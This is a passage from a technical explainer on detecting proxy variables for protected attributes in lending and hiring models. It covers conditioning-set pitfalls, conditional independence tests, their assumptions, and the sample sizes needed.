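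A strict list seems the better starting point, because people must then argue for each exception. A developer has every reason to argue for adding a useful variable, but if a long list excuses a proxy, the people it harms may never find out. American disparate impact law, which does not require proof of intent, follows a similar order. The plaintiff shows that a practice harms one group more than others, and the employer must then justify it.

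### Holding fixed a product of discrimination

In 1955, the Duke Power Company began to require a high-school diploma for promotion, which made far fewer Black employees eligible. The US Supreme Court ruled against the company in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) because the requirement had little relation to job performance. An analyst who compared only employees with the same schooling would have found little sign of discrimination.

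A simple model in *Supporting Information for Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, by Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, shows how this happens. Half of the employees are Black, half have a diploma, and being Black and having a diploma have a correlation of ρ. Experience (E) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to either. Employees with a diploma are promoted with probability E, and those without one are never promoted.

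Black and white employees have the same chance of promotion when experience and diploma are both held fixed. When only experience is held fixed, the average gap in promotion rates is ρ/2. If ρ is −0.4, for example, 30% of Black employees and 70% of white employees have diplomas, and the promotion rates are 15% and 35%. An analyst screening past promotions as a feature for a new model would keep the feature under the first conditioning set and drop it under the second.

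This is called *included-variable bias*. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues take the term from Ian Ayres in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (2018). The opposite mistake is *omitted-variable bias*, where an analyst leaves out a legitimate reason for a decision and sees discrimination that isn't there. For example, if loan officers consider payment history but the data doesn't include it, a fair lender can look biased. Many analysts try to avoid omissions by controlling for everything on record in a "kitchen-sink" regression, but this makes included-variable bias more likely.

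Jung and his co-authors replace the list of controls with a single number, each person's estimated risk. In lending, this is the probability of default, which they estimate from all the available data, including the protected attribute. They check whether people with the same risk receive the same decisions. A diploma would count only as far as it predicted performance. The method needs an accurately recorded outcome, because bias in the performance records would carry over into the estimated risk.

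### Holding fixed a collider

Suppose S and talent (T) are independent fair coin flips, and a college admits anyone with S = 1 or T = 1. Of 400 applicants, 100 have each combination of S and T, and the college rejects only the 100 with S = 0 and T = 0. All 100 admitted students with S = 0 are talented, compared with 100 of the 200 with S = 1.

An analyst who holds admission fixed will therefore find that all admitted students with S = 0 are talented, compared with half of those with S = 1, and will discard talent as a proxy. Yet talent is independent of S among applicants. Holding admission fixed creates the dependence, which amounts to about 0.25 bits of mutual information among admitted students, more than 20 times the figure for car ownership with nothing held fixed.

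Conditioning on the recorded outcome can cause the same error. If sex and skill both influenced past hiring decisions, skill becomes linked to sex once the analyst holds hiring fixed.

Admissible variables are often colliders too, because most of them have causes other than S. In another of Dutta and colleagues' examples, a coding-test score depends on ability and also, through a bias in the test, on sex. A model accurately estimates each applicant's ability from the score and other features, and hires on ability alone. If the bias is against women, a woman needs more ability than a man to reach the same score, so among people with equal scores the model hires more women. Conditional mutual information is therefore above zero, which makes the model look unfair even though sex has no influence on its decisions.

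Dutta and colleagues try to avoid this false alarm by splitting conditional mutual information into two parts. *Synergistic information* about S appears only when the decision and the admissible variable are considered together. *Unique information* about S is in the decision but not in the admissible variable. In the coding-test example, all the information is synergistic, so a measure based on unique information is correctly zero, but the measure is also zero for the job advertisement, where the discrimination is real.

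Sometimes no measure can distinguish the fair case from the unfair one. Suppose a fault in a coding test reverses women's scores, so that able women score low, and a model corrects for the fault and selects able people of both sexes. In the records, the model selected high-scoring men and low-scoring women, exactly as in the records for the job advertisement. Only someone who knows how the scores came about can tell the two cases apart. Dutta and colleagues prove more generally that no measure computed from the data alone has all six properties they want.

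Before adding a variable to the conditioning set, an analyst should consider whether S and the feature, or S and some cause of the feature, both influence that variable. If they might, finding that S and the feature are dependent with the variable held fixed is only weak evidence for removing the feature.

### Leaving the admissible variable out of the model

Galhotra and colleagues' fairness guarantee covers a predictor trained on both the admissible variables and the selected features. A developer may later want to drop an admissible variable, perhaps because it costs money to collect or because it correlates with sex and looks risky.

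Part of the guarantee still holds for features that passed the test against S. Approvals based only on car ownership are still independent of group among people with the same income. But the model now uses car ownership as a substitute for income, and so also picks up information about group. Income, the accepted reason for the gap in approvals, is no longer in the model.

The guarantee can fail completely for features that SeqSel kept in its second phase. Suppose loan type is admissible, and 70% of men but 30% of women apply for car loans. Men and women alike repay 90% of car loans and 70% of other loans. The title Mr or Ms passes phase two because it doesn't help predict repayment once loan type is fixed.

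If the developer then removes loan type, title does help predict repayment, since men repay 84% of their loans and women 76%. A lender that uses only title and requires an 80% chance of repayment would approve every man and refuse every woman, including the women who want car loans. With loan type in the model, it would approve car loans for both sexes and refuse the other loans. A developer who removes an admissible variable from the model should also remove it from the conditioning set and rerun the tests.

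### Samples that someone has already selected

An analyst can condition on a variable without meaning to. A lender sees repayment only for the loans it approved, and a college has exam marks only for the students it admitted, so any test on these records conditions on selection. In the coin example, if the college's database contains only admitted students, talent will fail the test even with an empty conditioning set.

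How a dataset is selected can also hide a proxy. In the model of Duke Power, everyone who was promoted had a diploma. In a dataset of promoted employees, the diploma column would be constant and would therefore pass every conditional independence test, even though having a diploma is correlated with race in the workforce as a whole.

Jung and colleagues worked with a selected sample of this kind, 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City between 2008 and 2011. They estimated that, of the people stopped, 2.7% of white people, 1.5% of Black people and 1.7% of Hispanic people were carrying a weapon. These rates are a poor guide to how often each group carries weapons in general, because officers may have stopped Black and Hispanic people on less evidence, which would lower the share found armed. The researchers consider the difference weak evidence of bias in the stops, since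 officers may also stop people for reasons unrelated to weapons.

Data on everyone who could have been selected will correct a selected sample, but adding conditioning variables generally won't. A lender may already have such data for part of the procedure. SeqSel's first phase doesn't use the outcome, so the lender can run it on all applicants and needs to rely on borrowers only for the second phase.

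### Reporting results under several sets

Testing with two conditioning sets is more informative than testing with either one alone. *Auditing for Demographic Bias in Opaque Rankings* (Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a ranking of people is independent of S, first with nothing held fixed and then with task-relevant features held fixed. The ranking passes the audit if both tests find independence. A link that disappears in the second test suggests that S influences the ranking indirectly, through the task-relevant features. The paper interprets a link in the second test as direct influence. This interpretation is least reliable when the link appears only in the second test, because a collider among the task-relevant features would produce the same pattern.

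The analyst should choose the conditioning sets before seeing any results. Otherwise, a developer who wants to keep a profitable feature can search for a set that lets it pass. Huang and Hooker's protocol fixes all the design choices in advance and allows three verdicts: pass, fail and insufficient information. The third matters because a test on a small sample may find no link under any set, even if one exists. It also helps readers to know why each variable was judged admissible and how people came to be in the data.

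Jung and colleagues present their results on the New York stops in a way that others could copy. Their question was whether officers frisked some groups more than others after a stop. The table shows the odds that an officer frisked a Black or Hispanic person, relative to the odds for a white person:

| Held fixed | Black pedestrians | Hispanic pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
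| Everything recorded before the frisk, except hair and eye colour | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
| Estimated risk of carrying a weapon | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The disparity is larger with risk held fixed than with nothing held fixed, because the white people in the sample were more likely to be armed and officers still frisked them less. Race might seem to make little difference in the second row, which compares people who were alike in respects such as "furtive movements". Officers recorded these more often for some races than others, and they poorly predict whether someone has a weapon.

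The last row adjusts for location, for readers who think police may reasonably frisk more people in some neighbourhoods than in others. Location accounts for part of the disparity for Hispanic pedestrians but almost none of it for Black pedestrians. The researchers also checked whether something the officers saw but didn't record could explain the results. Even if such a factor tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon, officers would still have frisked Black and Hispanic pedestrians more often than white pedestrians with the same risk.

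## How do the statistical tests work, and what does each assume?

Once the conditioning set is settled, the analyst still has to judge whether the remaining link between a feature and the protected attribute is larger than chance would produce. Car ownership made this easy, because both groups owned cars at exactly the same rate within each income band. Suppose the lender also has a neighbourhood flag, a yes/no column that marks addresses in certain areas, for the same 2,000 people:

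| | Group A: people | Group A: flagged | Group B: people | Group B: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 600 | 360 | 300 | 150 |
| Low income | 400 | 160 | 700 | 210 |

At high income, 60% of group A and 50% of group B have the flag. At low income, the figures are 40% and 30%.

### Comparing people within strata

The *Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test* suits a yes/no feature, two groups and a conditioning set with only a few possible values. The analyst splits people into *strata*, each containing everyone with the same value of Z, and works out how many members of group A would have the flag in each stratum if flag and group were unrelated there. The test adds up the differences between the actual and expected numbers, squares the total and divides by its variance:

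CMH = [Σ (a − E)]² / Σ V

E = rc / n  and  V = r(n − r)c(n − c) / [n²(n − 1)]

In a stratum, n is the number of people, r is the number in group A, c is the number with the flag, and a is the number in group A with the flag.

At high income, the expected number is 600 × 510 / 900 = 340, and the actual number is 360. At low income, the expected number is 134.5 and the actual number is 160. The differences add up to 45.5, the variances are 49.2 and 56.9, and the statistic is about 19.5. If the flag were independent of group given income, the statistic would exceed 3.84 in 5% of samples and 19.5 in about one sample in 100,000, so the flag fails the test. Some software applies a *continuity correction*, first subtracting 0.5 from the total difference, which gives a statistic of 19.1. For car ownership, the statistic is exactly zero.

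Two income bands hold income fixed only crudely. If members of group A earn more than members of group B within the high band, and better-paid people live in flagged areas, the flag could fail the test even though exact income explains the whole link between flag and group. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026) point out in their survey of the common tests, *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, that binning a variable changes the hypothesis from independence given the original values to independence given the bins. Narrower bands reduce the problem but put fewer people in each stratum.

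The test can also miss a proxy whose link to group changes direction between income bands. Suppose the low-income row instead showed the flag for 140 of the 400 people in group A and 300 of the 700 in group B. Group A would then have 20 more flags than expected at high income and 20 fewer at low income. These differences cancel, so the statistic is zero even though the flag is related to group in both bands.

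The *stratified chi-squared test* avoids this by squaring the differences before adding them. It compares the actual count O with the expected count E in every cell of every stratum:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

The reversed flag scores 14.7, and a score that high would occur by chance about six times in 10,000. The test is slightly less sensitive when all the gaps point the same way. The original flag also scores 19.5 on this test, but its p-value is higher, about six in 100,000, because a sum over two strata varies more by chance. The test also works when the feature or the protected attribute has more than two categories.

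The statistic in the closely related G² test is twice the number of people times the estimated conditional mutual information, calculated with natural logarithms. For the original flag, G² is 19.4, so the estimated conditional mutual information is about 0.005. G² also grows with the number of people, so a small p-value is weak evidence that a link is strong enough to matter.

### Correlating what Z leaves unexplained

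Stratifying doesn't work when Z is continuous. If the lender records income to the dollar, few people share a value, so the analyst has to model the effect of income instead.

*Partial correlation* does this with straight lines. The analyst fits a linear regression that predicts X from Z and another that predicts S from Z. The *residuals* are the differences between the real values and the predictions, and the partial correlation r is the correlation between the two sets of residuals. Fisher's transformation turns r into a statistic that can be compared with a standard normal distribution:

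√(n − |Z| − 3) × ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

Here |Z| is the number of conditioning variables. With group and flag coded as 0 and 1, the original flag has a partial correlation of 0.099 with group and a statistic of 4.42. The square of the statistic is 19.6, almost the same as the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel statistic. The two nearly agree because Z has only two values here, so a straight line fits the average in each income band exactly.

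When the variables jointly follow a normal distribution, zero partial correlation is equivalent to conditional independence. Otherwise, the test can make both kinds of error. Suppose members of group A and flagged addresses are both most common at middle incomes. A straight line cannot fit this pattern, so both sets of residuals tend to be positive at middle incomes and negative elsewhere. This makes the residuals correlated, and a harmless feature fails the test. The test also misses nonlinear links, including the reversed flag.

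For a protected attribute with categories, an analyst can instead fit two logistic regression models, one predicting S from Z and the other from both Z and X. If adding X improves the fit by more than chance would, the feature fails. This test handles categorical and numerical features together, but it still depends on choosing the right form of model. For example, it would also miss the reversed flag unless the model included a term that lets the flag's effect vary with income.

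### The generalised covariance measure

Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proposed a test that works with any regression method, such as a random forest. The analyst predicts X from Z and S from Z, and multiplies each person's two residuals to get a product R. The test then asks whether the average product differs from zero:

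T = √n × mean(R) / standard deviation(R)

In large samples, T follows a standard normal distribution if X and S are independent given Z and the regressions are good enough. For the original flag, T is 4.37.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the products also corrects a fault in partial correlation. Shah and Peters give an example in which X and S are each equal to Z multiplied by separate random noise. Both vary more when Z is far from zero, so large residuals tend to occur together, but their signs are unrelated. Partial correlation underestimates the variance of the products by a factor of three if Z and the noise are normal. In large samples, a partial correlation test meant to reject 5% of harmless features would then reject about 26%.

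The regressions need not be very accurate, because the bias in T depends on the product of their errors. Shah and Peters require the product of the two mean squared errors to shrink faster than 1/n. Suppose the residuals have a standard deviation of 1, and both regressions are off by 0.1 in the same direction for everyone. With 2,000 people, this shifts T by √2,000 × 0.1 × 0.1, or about 0.45, and the test rejects a harmless feature about 7% of the time. With 200,000 people and the same errors, the shift is 4.5, and the test rejects the feature almost every time. A larger sample therefore makes the test less reliable unless the regressions also become more accurate.

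With two groups, the measure compares only the average of X in each group, after allowing for Z. Suppose both groups have the same average savings at every income, but savings vary more in group A. Very high or very low savings would then suggest group A, and the test would miss it. An analyst can catch this by also testing X² or several other functions of X, taking the largest T, and raising the threshold to allow for the extra tests. The measure also misses the reversed flag, because the average product is zero. A weighted version multiplies each product by a function of Z, so that positive and negative links need not cancel.

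### Kernel tests

Kernel tests look for any smooth relationship, including differences in spread and links that change direction. The best-known is the kernel conditional independence test, or KCI, from Zhang (2012), in *Kernel-based Conditional Independence Test and Application in Causal Discovery*. A *kernel* is a function that scores how similar two values are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

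k(x, x′) = exp[−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²]

This equals 1 for identical values and falls towards zero as they move apart. The length scale ℓ controls how fast it falls.

The analyst computes these scores for every pair of people, which gives one table of similarities for X and another for S. A regression on Z then adjusts both tables for what Z predicts. He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, write the statistic as an average over all pairs of different people, i and j:

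KCI = average of K_Z(i, j) × K_X|Z(i, j) × K_S|Z(i, j)

K_X|Z and K_S|Z are the adjusted tables, and K_Z holds the similarities in Z. The statistic is large when people with similar unexplained values of X also tend to have similar unexplained values of S. If X and S are independent given Z, the statistic's distribution is approximately a weighted sum of chi-squared variables, which the analyst can use to estimate a threshold.

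The table for Z determines whether opposite links cancel. If K_Z is 1 for every pair, the test in effect adds up the links at all incomes and then squares the total, so it misses the reversed flag. If K_Z is close to zero for people in different income bands, the test squares the link within each band before adding, as the stratified chi-squared test does. He et al. show that the generalised covariance measure is nearly a special case of KCI, with the simplest kernels for X and S and a constant kernel for Z.

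KCI is slow because its running time grows with the cube of the number of records, n. The *randomised conditional independence test*, or RCIT, approximates it by replacing each table of similarities with a small number of random wave-shaped functions of the data. It removes the part of these functions that Z predicts and tests whether the remainders are correlated. Its running time grows with n × d², where d is the number of random functions. For 30,000 records and 100 functions, this is 300 million steps, compared with 27 trillion for KCI, ignoring constant factors.

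Both tests require the analyst to make several choices, such as which kernels and length scales to use. Averin and colleagues add that the standard versions assume continuous variables, so categorical features such as job titles need special treatment.

### Conditional randomisation tests

A *conditional randomisation test* compares the real feature with artificial copies that are harmless by construction. Banerjee (2025), in *Conditional Independence Testing Using Exchangeable Pairs*, describes the method, which Candès and colleagues introduced in 2018. The analyst must know the distribution of X given Z. For each person, the analyst draws a new value of X from that distribution, using only the person's Z. The copy has the same relationship with Z as the real feature, but no further link to S. The analyst computes some measure of the link between feature and group for the real data and for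 many copies. The p-value is then:

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the real feature) / (1 + number of copies)

This controls the Type I error exactly, in samples of any size and with any measure of the link. But the power depends on the measure, and computing the measure for hundreds of copies can be slow, especially if each copy requires training a model.

When Z has few values, the analyst can shuffle the existing values of X within each stratum without knowing their distribution. Shuffling the original flag within income bands would give group A an average of 474.5 flags, with a standard deviation of 10.3. The actual count is 520, or 4.4 standard deviations above that average. A test using this count would miss the reversed flag, because group A then has exactly the expected 500 flags in total.

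Lenders rarely know the distribution of a feature X given income Z, but they may be able to estimate it well. A lender that knows race for only a few customers has X and Z for all of them, so it can use every record for the estimate. With an estimated distribution, the test loses its exact guarantee, and a poor estimate can make it worse than the alternatives. Fröhlich, Kostić and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Scalable and Valid Conditional Independence Testing with Spectral Representations*, tested two methods that use neural networks to learn the distribution. With 1,000 records and 50 to 300 conditioning variables, both methods rejected conditional independence too often when it was true.

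Another option is to shuffle X among people with similar, rather than identical, values of Z. One such method controlled false rejections in the same benchmark, but not in a second experiment where X and S changed rapidly with Z, so that people with similar values of Z were not comparable.

### Why every test needs an assumption

These methods all assume something about how Z is related to X or S. Shah and Peters proved that this is unavoidable when Z is continuous. If a test rejects independence with probability at most α for every continuous distribution in which X and S are independent given Z, it also rejects with probability at most α for every distribution in which they are dependent. With α at 0.05, such a test would detect any given proxy at most 5% of the time, which is no better than rejecting 5% of features at random.

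The reason is that Z can contain information too fine for a test to find. In an example from He and colleagues, X and S each equal the thirtieth decimal digit of Z plus separate random noise. X and S will look strongly related, and Z will look irrelevant. But Z determines the digit, so once Z is known exactly, only the unrelated noise remains, and X and S are independent given Z.

Shah and Peters use this idea to construct a harmless version of any proxy. They start with data in which X depends on S given Z, then alter digits of Z far past the decimal point so that they encode X. The change is too small to affect the test result. But X can now be recovered from Z, so S provides no further information about X, and the two are independent given Z. A test that rarely rejects independence for the harmless version must therefore rarely reject it for the real proxy.

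The theorem does not apply when Z has a limited number of values, because the analyst can run an ordinary independence test within each one. Hore, Soloff and colleagues (2026), in *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity*, list three assumptions that make testing possible for continuous Z:

- The data follow a specific model, such as the normal distribution behind partial correlation.
- The analyst knows the distribution of X given Z, or can estimate it well, as in a conditional randomisation test.
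- The distribution of X changes smoothly with Z, so that people with similar incomes are comparable.

The test relies on a fourth assumption, that X tends to rise with Z, as credit limits might rise with income. The analyst pairs a member of group A with a member of group B who earns at least as much. If group makes no difference once income is known, the person from group B should usually have the higher limit. The test randomly swaps the limits within pairs many times, and rejects independence if group A's limits, compared with group B's, are higher in the real data than in nearly all the swapped versions. It controls the Type I error in samples of any size, and the analyst doesn't have to estimate a distribution. But if credit limits fall with income over some range, a rejection may only mean that the assumption was wrong.

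### Does unlimited data solve the problem?

Most tests in practical use have a weaker guarantee than the theorem requires. For each distribution in which X and S are independent given Z, the false rejection rate eventually falls to α or below as the sample grows. This guarantee is *pointwise*, because the sample size needed may differ between distributions. Until recently, it was unclear whether a test with this guarantee could also eventually detect every dependence.

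*Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) proves that when Z is continuous, any test with the pointwise guarantee has power barely above α against some dependent distributions, however large the sample. This holds even if the dependent distributions are perfectly smooth. Zhang's original KCI paper sketched a proof that would have implied the opposite, but Sutherland found an error in it, and one of the KCI paper's authors agreed that there was a gap.

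The proof uses patterns in which incomes are divided into very thin alternating bands. In every other band, everyone belongs to group A and has the flag, and in the rest, everyone belongs to group B and does not. Exact income determines both group and flag, so they are independent given income. But if income is blurred at all, the flag looks like a perfect proxy. Sutherland combines infinitely many such patterns, each finer and rarer than the last, into a single distribution. A test that detects every real dependence keeps making mistakes on this distribution as the sample grows.

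Sutherland also proves a positive result. A test can have the pointwise guarantee and still reject every dependent distribution with probability above α. If Δ measures the strength of the dependence and the analyst chooses a threshold δ, the test's power approaches:

α + (1 − α) × min(1, Δ / δ)

With enough data, the test detects every link at least as strong as δ. With α at 0.05, it detects a link of strength δ/10 only 14.5% of the time, even with unlimited data. Lowering δ as the sample grows would let the test eventually detect every link, but the guarantee against false rejections would then fail for some distributions.

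### Why tests fail in practice

The theorem doesn't explain why the tests often fail on ordinary data, because real incomes don't encode group membership in their thirtieth decimal place. He and colleagues trace the failures of KCI to errors in estimating the effect of Z. If the analyst knew exactly how Z affects X and S, a version of KCI could control false rejections at any sample size and detect any dependence given enough data. In practice, the analyst has to estimate these effects by regression, and the estimation errors leave some dependence on Z in both sets of residuals.

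In one simulation, KCI wrongly rejected conditional independence 21% of the time when a single variable in Z affected both the averages of X and S and the link between them, and 10% of the time when separate variables did. As with the generalised covariance measure, a larger test sample makes the problem worse unless the regressions improve too.

He and colleagues also found that power depends heavily on the kernel for Z. They simulated two variables whose correlation, after allowing for Z, follows a sine wave as Z changes. The correlation averages zero, so the generalised covariance measure cannot detect it. KCI can, but only with a suitable length scale. If the scale is too long, positive and negative correlations cancel, and if it is too short, each person has too few neighbours for comparison. In one version, where Z has a standard deviation of 1, the true value of KCI is about 0.02 for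 a length scale of 0.1, 0.10 for a scale of 1, and 0.004 for a scale of 10.

The researchers chose the length scale that gave the strongest signal on a separate part of the data. This increased power but could increase false rejections, because the chosen scale may pick up regression errors instead of a real link. The problem appeared when they trained the regressions on 200 records and largely disappeared with 1,000.

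The tests become less reliable with many conditioning variables. In the benchmark by Fröhlich and colleagues, KCI and RCIT both rejected true independence too often. In a second set of simulations of the same size, the generalised covariance measure kept false rejections under control but had very little power. Low power is the more serious failure for an analyst looking for proxies, because it means missing them, while false rejections mainly reduce accuracy.

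The choice of test can change the result on real data too. Fröhlich and colleagues tested whether gene activity in breast tumours helps predict survival once 384 features of a microscope image are known. KCI did not reject independence at the 0.05 level, but their own test, SpectralCIT, rejected it with a p-value below 0.001. They take this as evidence that SpectralCIT is more sensitive, and adding gene activity raised a prediction model's accuracy from 91% to 95%. But the 1,341 records were image patches from only 135 microscope slides, with up to ten patches per slide. The tests assume independent records, and counting one patient several times can make a p-value far too small. A lender would have the same problem if its data listed each loan separately and some people had many loans.

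### Choosing a test

Averin and colleagues recommend choosing a test by the type of data, the size of the conditioning set and the computing time available. They caution that their advice rests mainly on theory and still needs checking in experiments. The table adapts it to proxy screening:

| Data | Suitable test | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Categorical feature, few values of Z | Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel and stratified chi-squared | Enough people in each stratum |
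| Continuous variables, roughly normal | Partial correlation | No curves or changes in spread when residuals are plotted against Z |
| Mixed types or continuous Z | Generalised covariance measure or logistic regression | Accurate predictions of X and S on new records |
| Continuous variables with complex links | KCI for small datasets, RCIT for large ones | False rejections on simulated harmless features |
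| Well-understood distribution of X given Z | Conditional randomisation | Simulated copies that resemble the real feature |

Race and sex are categories, and lenders' records usually mix categories with amounts of money, so partial correlation rarely suits them. If there are only a few admissible variables, each with few values, the two stratified tests are easy to explain, and each compensates for the other's weaknesses. If the conditioning set includes income or another continuous variable, the generalised covariance measure is a reasonable first test, and RCIT can then check for links that cancel out or affect only the spread.

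An analyst can also check a test before relying on it by modeling the feature from Z alone, generating several hundred artificial copies from the model, and testing each copy against the real protected attribute, S. At a threshold of 0.05, the test should reject independence for about 5% of the copies. If it does so for 20%, a rejection for the real feature is weak evidence that the feature is a proxy. To check power, the analyst can make the copies depend on S by a known amount and count how often the test detects the dependence.

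## What happens when the sample is small, unbalanced or missing the protected attribute?

SeqSel keeps a feature if a test finds no link to the protected attribute, so it is more likely to keep proxies when the data are weak. Its fairness proof doesn't prevent this, because the proof covers features that are actually independent of the protected attribute, and a developer knows only which features passed a test. Averin and colleagues note that algorithms that build causal graphs from independence tests assume, among other things, that the test results are correct, and SeqSel relies on the same assumption.

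With 2,000 people, the neighbourhood flag clearly failed the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test. Suppose the lender has a tenth of those records, with the same percentages throughout:

| | Group A: people | Group A: flagged | Group B: people | Group B: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 60 | 36 | 30 | 15 |
| Low income | 40 | 16 | 70 | 21 |

Group A is still ten percentage points more likely to have the flag in each income band, but the statistic falls from 19.5 to about 1.9 and the p-value rises to about 0.16, so the same feature now passes. If the true gap is ten points, a test on 200 people detects it only about 28% of the time.

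### How many records a test needs

An analyst can estimate the necessary sample size before running any tests. Suppose a fraction f of the records belong to group A, and the feature occurs at rates p_A and p_B in the two groups. With nothing held fixed, the total number of records needed is approximately:

N = (z_α + z_β)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) / f + p_B(1 − p_B) / (1 − f)] / (p_A − p_B)²

z_α is 1.96 for a threshold of 0.05, and z_β is 0.84 for a power of 80%. If the rates are 55% and 50% and the groups are the same size, N is 7.85 × 0.995 / 0.0025, or about 3,100. The table shows how N grows as one group becomes rarer, with the feature's rate at 50% in the smaller group and either 55% or 60% in the larger one.

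| Smaller group's share of records | Records to detect a 5-point gap | Records to detect a 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,100 | 770 |
| 20% | 4,900 | 1,220 |
| 5% | 16,500 | 4,120 |
| 1% | 79,300 | 19,800 |

The size of the smaller group limits the test's power. Detecting the five-point gap with 80% power takes at least 785 members of that group. With only 400, the power stays below about 52%, even if the lender adds millions of records from the larger group. A dataset can therefore be large enough to find proxies for sex but too small to find proxies for membership of a small ethnic minority.

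A stricter threshold also lets more proxies through. At Galhotra and colleagues' default of 0.01, detecting the five-point gap with equal groups takes about 4,600 records instead of 3,100. With the 800 records in their German Credit training set, a simple comparison of rates at that threshold has 80% power only for gaps of about 12 points or more, even with equal groups. They also tried thresholds up to 0.05 and report stable results, with accuracy between 0.73 and 0.76 on German Credit. But accuracy is a poor measure of whether proxies have passed the test, because proxies often improve it.

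### Conditioning on many variables

Each yes/no variable in the conditioning set can double the number of strata. Eight such variables give up to 256 strata, and 12 give up to 4,096. A person who is alone in a stratum adds nothing to a stratified test, because there is nobody to compare them with.

The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test loses fairly little power when there are few strata relative to the sample size. If group membership is unrelated to the conditioning variables, each occupied stratum reduces the effective sample size by about one person. With 2,000 people spread evenly over 256 strata, the test is about as powerful as an unstratified test on 1,740 people. With 4,096 possible strata, the same 2,000 people occupy about 1,580, and the test is only as powerful as an unstratified test on about 420 people. The loss is greater if group membership is closely related to the conditioning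 variables, because many strata then contain only one group.

The stratified chi-squared test loses power faster because it adds up a separate statistic for each stratum, and each one adds random variation. Suppose a single statistic would detect a link 80% of the time. If the same total evidence is spread over 10 strata, the power falls to about 42%. With 100 strata it is about 14%, and with 1,000 it is about 7%, barely above the 5% false alarm rate.

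No test can avoid this problem entirely. Canonne, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2017), in *Testing Conditional Independence of Discrete Distributions*, worked out how many records a test needs in the worst case when the feature and the protected attribute each have two values and there are d strata. Up to a constant factor, the number is:

max[√d / ε², min(d^(7/8) / ε, d^(6/7) / ε^(8/7))]

Here ε is the distance between the true distribution and the nearest one in which X and S are independent given Z. The distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. For the neighbourhood flag, ε is at most about 0.045. The formula doesn't give exact sample sizes, because the constant is unknown, but it does show that doubling the number of strata multiplies the number of records needed by about 1.4 when there are few strata and by about 1.8 when there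 are many.

Their test uses only strata with at least four records. If 2,000 people fell at random into 4,096 equally likely strata, only about seven strata would have that many. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test can use strata with two people, but only because it tests for a link that runs in the same direction overall. In *Comments on "Testing Conditional Independence of Discrete Distributions"*, Kim (2022) corrected an error in the proof of a more general result, which covers variables with more than two values, and showed that the result still holds.

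Sparse strata also make the standard tests' thresholds unreliable, because those thresholds come from large-sample approximations. Kim, Neykov and colleagues (2023), in *Conditional Independence Testing for Discrete Distributions*, prove that the chi-squared and G² tests have less power than the best possible tests when there are many categories. They recommend other statistics, with thresholds found by shuffling values within each stratum, though shuffling adds no information to the records.

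Neykov, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2020), in *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing*, study one continuous conditioning variable, such as exact income, and assume that the distributions change smoothly with it. When the feature and the protected attribute are categories, the smallest distance from conditional independence that a test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/5), where n is the number of records. Detecting a link half as strong therefore takes about 5.7 times as many records, whereas a simple comparison of two rates would need four times as many.

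If the feature and the protected attribute are continuous too, as when testing income against age, the rate is n^(−2s/(5s+2)), where s measures how smooth the distribution is. When s is 1, detecting a link half as strong takes about 11 times as many records. These rates are for the hardest cases, and some links are much easier to detect. In one simulation with categorical variables, the test detected the dependence in every run with 1,000 records.

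### Testing hundreds of features

A lender that tests 1,000 harmless features at a threshold of 0.05 should expect to reject about 50 of them. The usual fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.00005 here. The lender then rejects fewer harmless features but misses more proxies. A test that would detect a given proxy 80% of the time at the original threshold would detect it only about 10% of the time at the corrected one.

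Missed proxies also add up across tests. If a dataset contains 20 proxies and each test has 80% power, the procedure will miss four on average. If the tests are independent, it has only about a 1% chance of finding all 20. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 2.3 times as many records.

In Galhotra and colleagues' simulation with 1,000 records, SeqSel dropped about five harmless features when there were 500 features and about 47 when there were 1,000 features. GrpSel dropped none with up to 900 features. The default threshold of 0.01 should produce about five errors in 500 tests, which matches the first SeqSel result, but only about ten in 1,000 tests. One possible reason for the extra errors is that related features tend to fail the test together when the sample happens to be unbalanced.

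The conclusion that group testing reduces spurious results comes from an experiment that counted only the harmless features the procedures dropped, not the proxies they kept. A procedure that dropped no features would therefore have had a perfect score.

GrpSel is likely to miss more proxies than testing each feature alone, because a test of a large group mixes the evidence from one proxy with random variation from all the harmless features. If the group passes, GrpSel keeps the proxy along with the other features. When the group test adds up one statistic per feature, its power falls just as it does with many strata. A proxy that would be detected 80% of the time when tested alone has about a 14% chance of being detected in a group of 100, and 7% in a group of 1,000.

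Group testing works better when a group contains several proxies, because the test combines their evidence. Ten such proxies in a group of 100 would make the group fail about 99% of the time. GrpSel saves the most tests when proxies are rare, which is also when it is most likely to miss them. A developer could check for missed proxies by adding artificial proxies of known strength to the data and counting how many each procedure keeps.

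Testing a single feature can also involve many comparisons. Sharma's test flags a feature if members of a group make up a large enough share of the people with any one of its values. In a rare category, a high share may be due to chance, so Sharma suggests using a cautious lower estimate of the share. This estimate is 56% if all three people in a category are group members, and 94% if all 30 are. Using it prevents many false alarms, but a rare value that does reveal the group can pass because few people have it.

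### Passing with any subset

SeqSel's first phase accepts a variable if it passes the test with any subset of the admissible variables, so a proxy has 16 chances to pass when there are four admissible variables. If each test had 80% power and the errors were independent, at least one test would miss the proxy 97% of the time. Errors in tests on the same records tend to be correlated, so the true figure is probably lower, but it cannot be below 20%, the miss rate of a single test.

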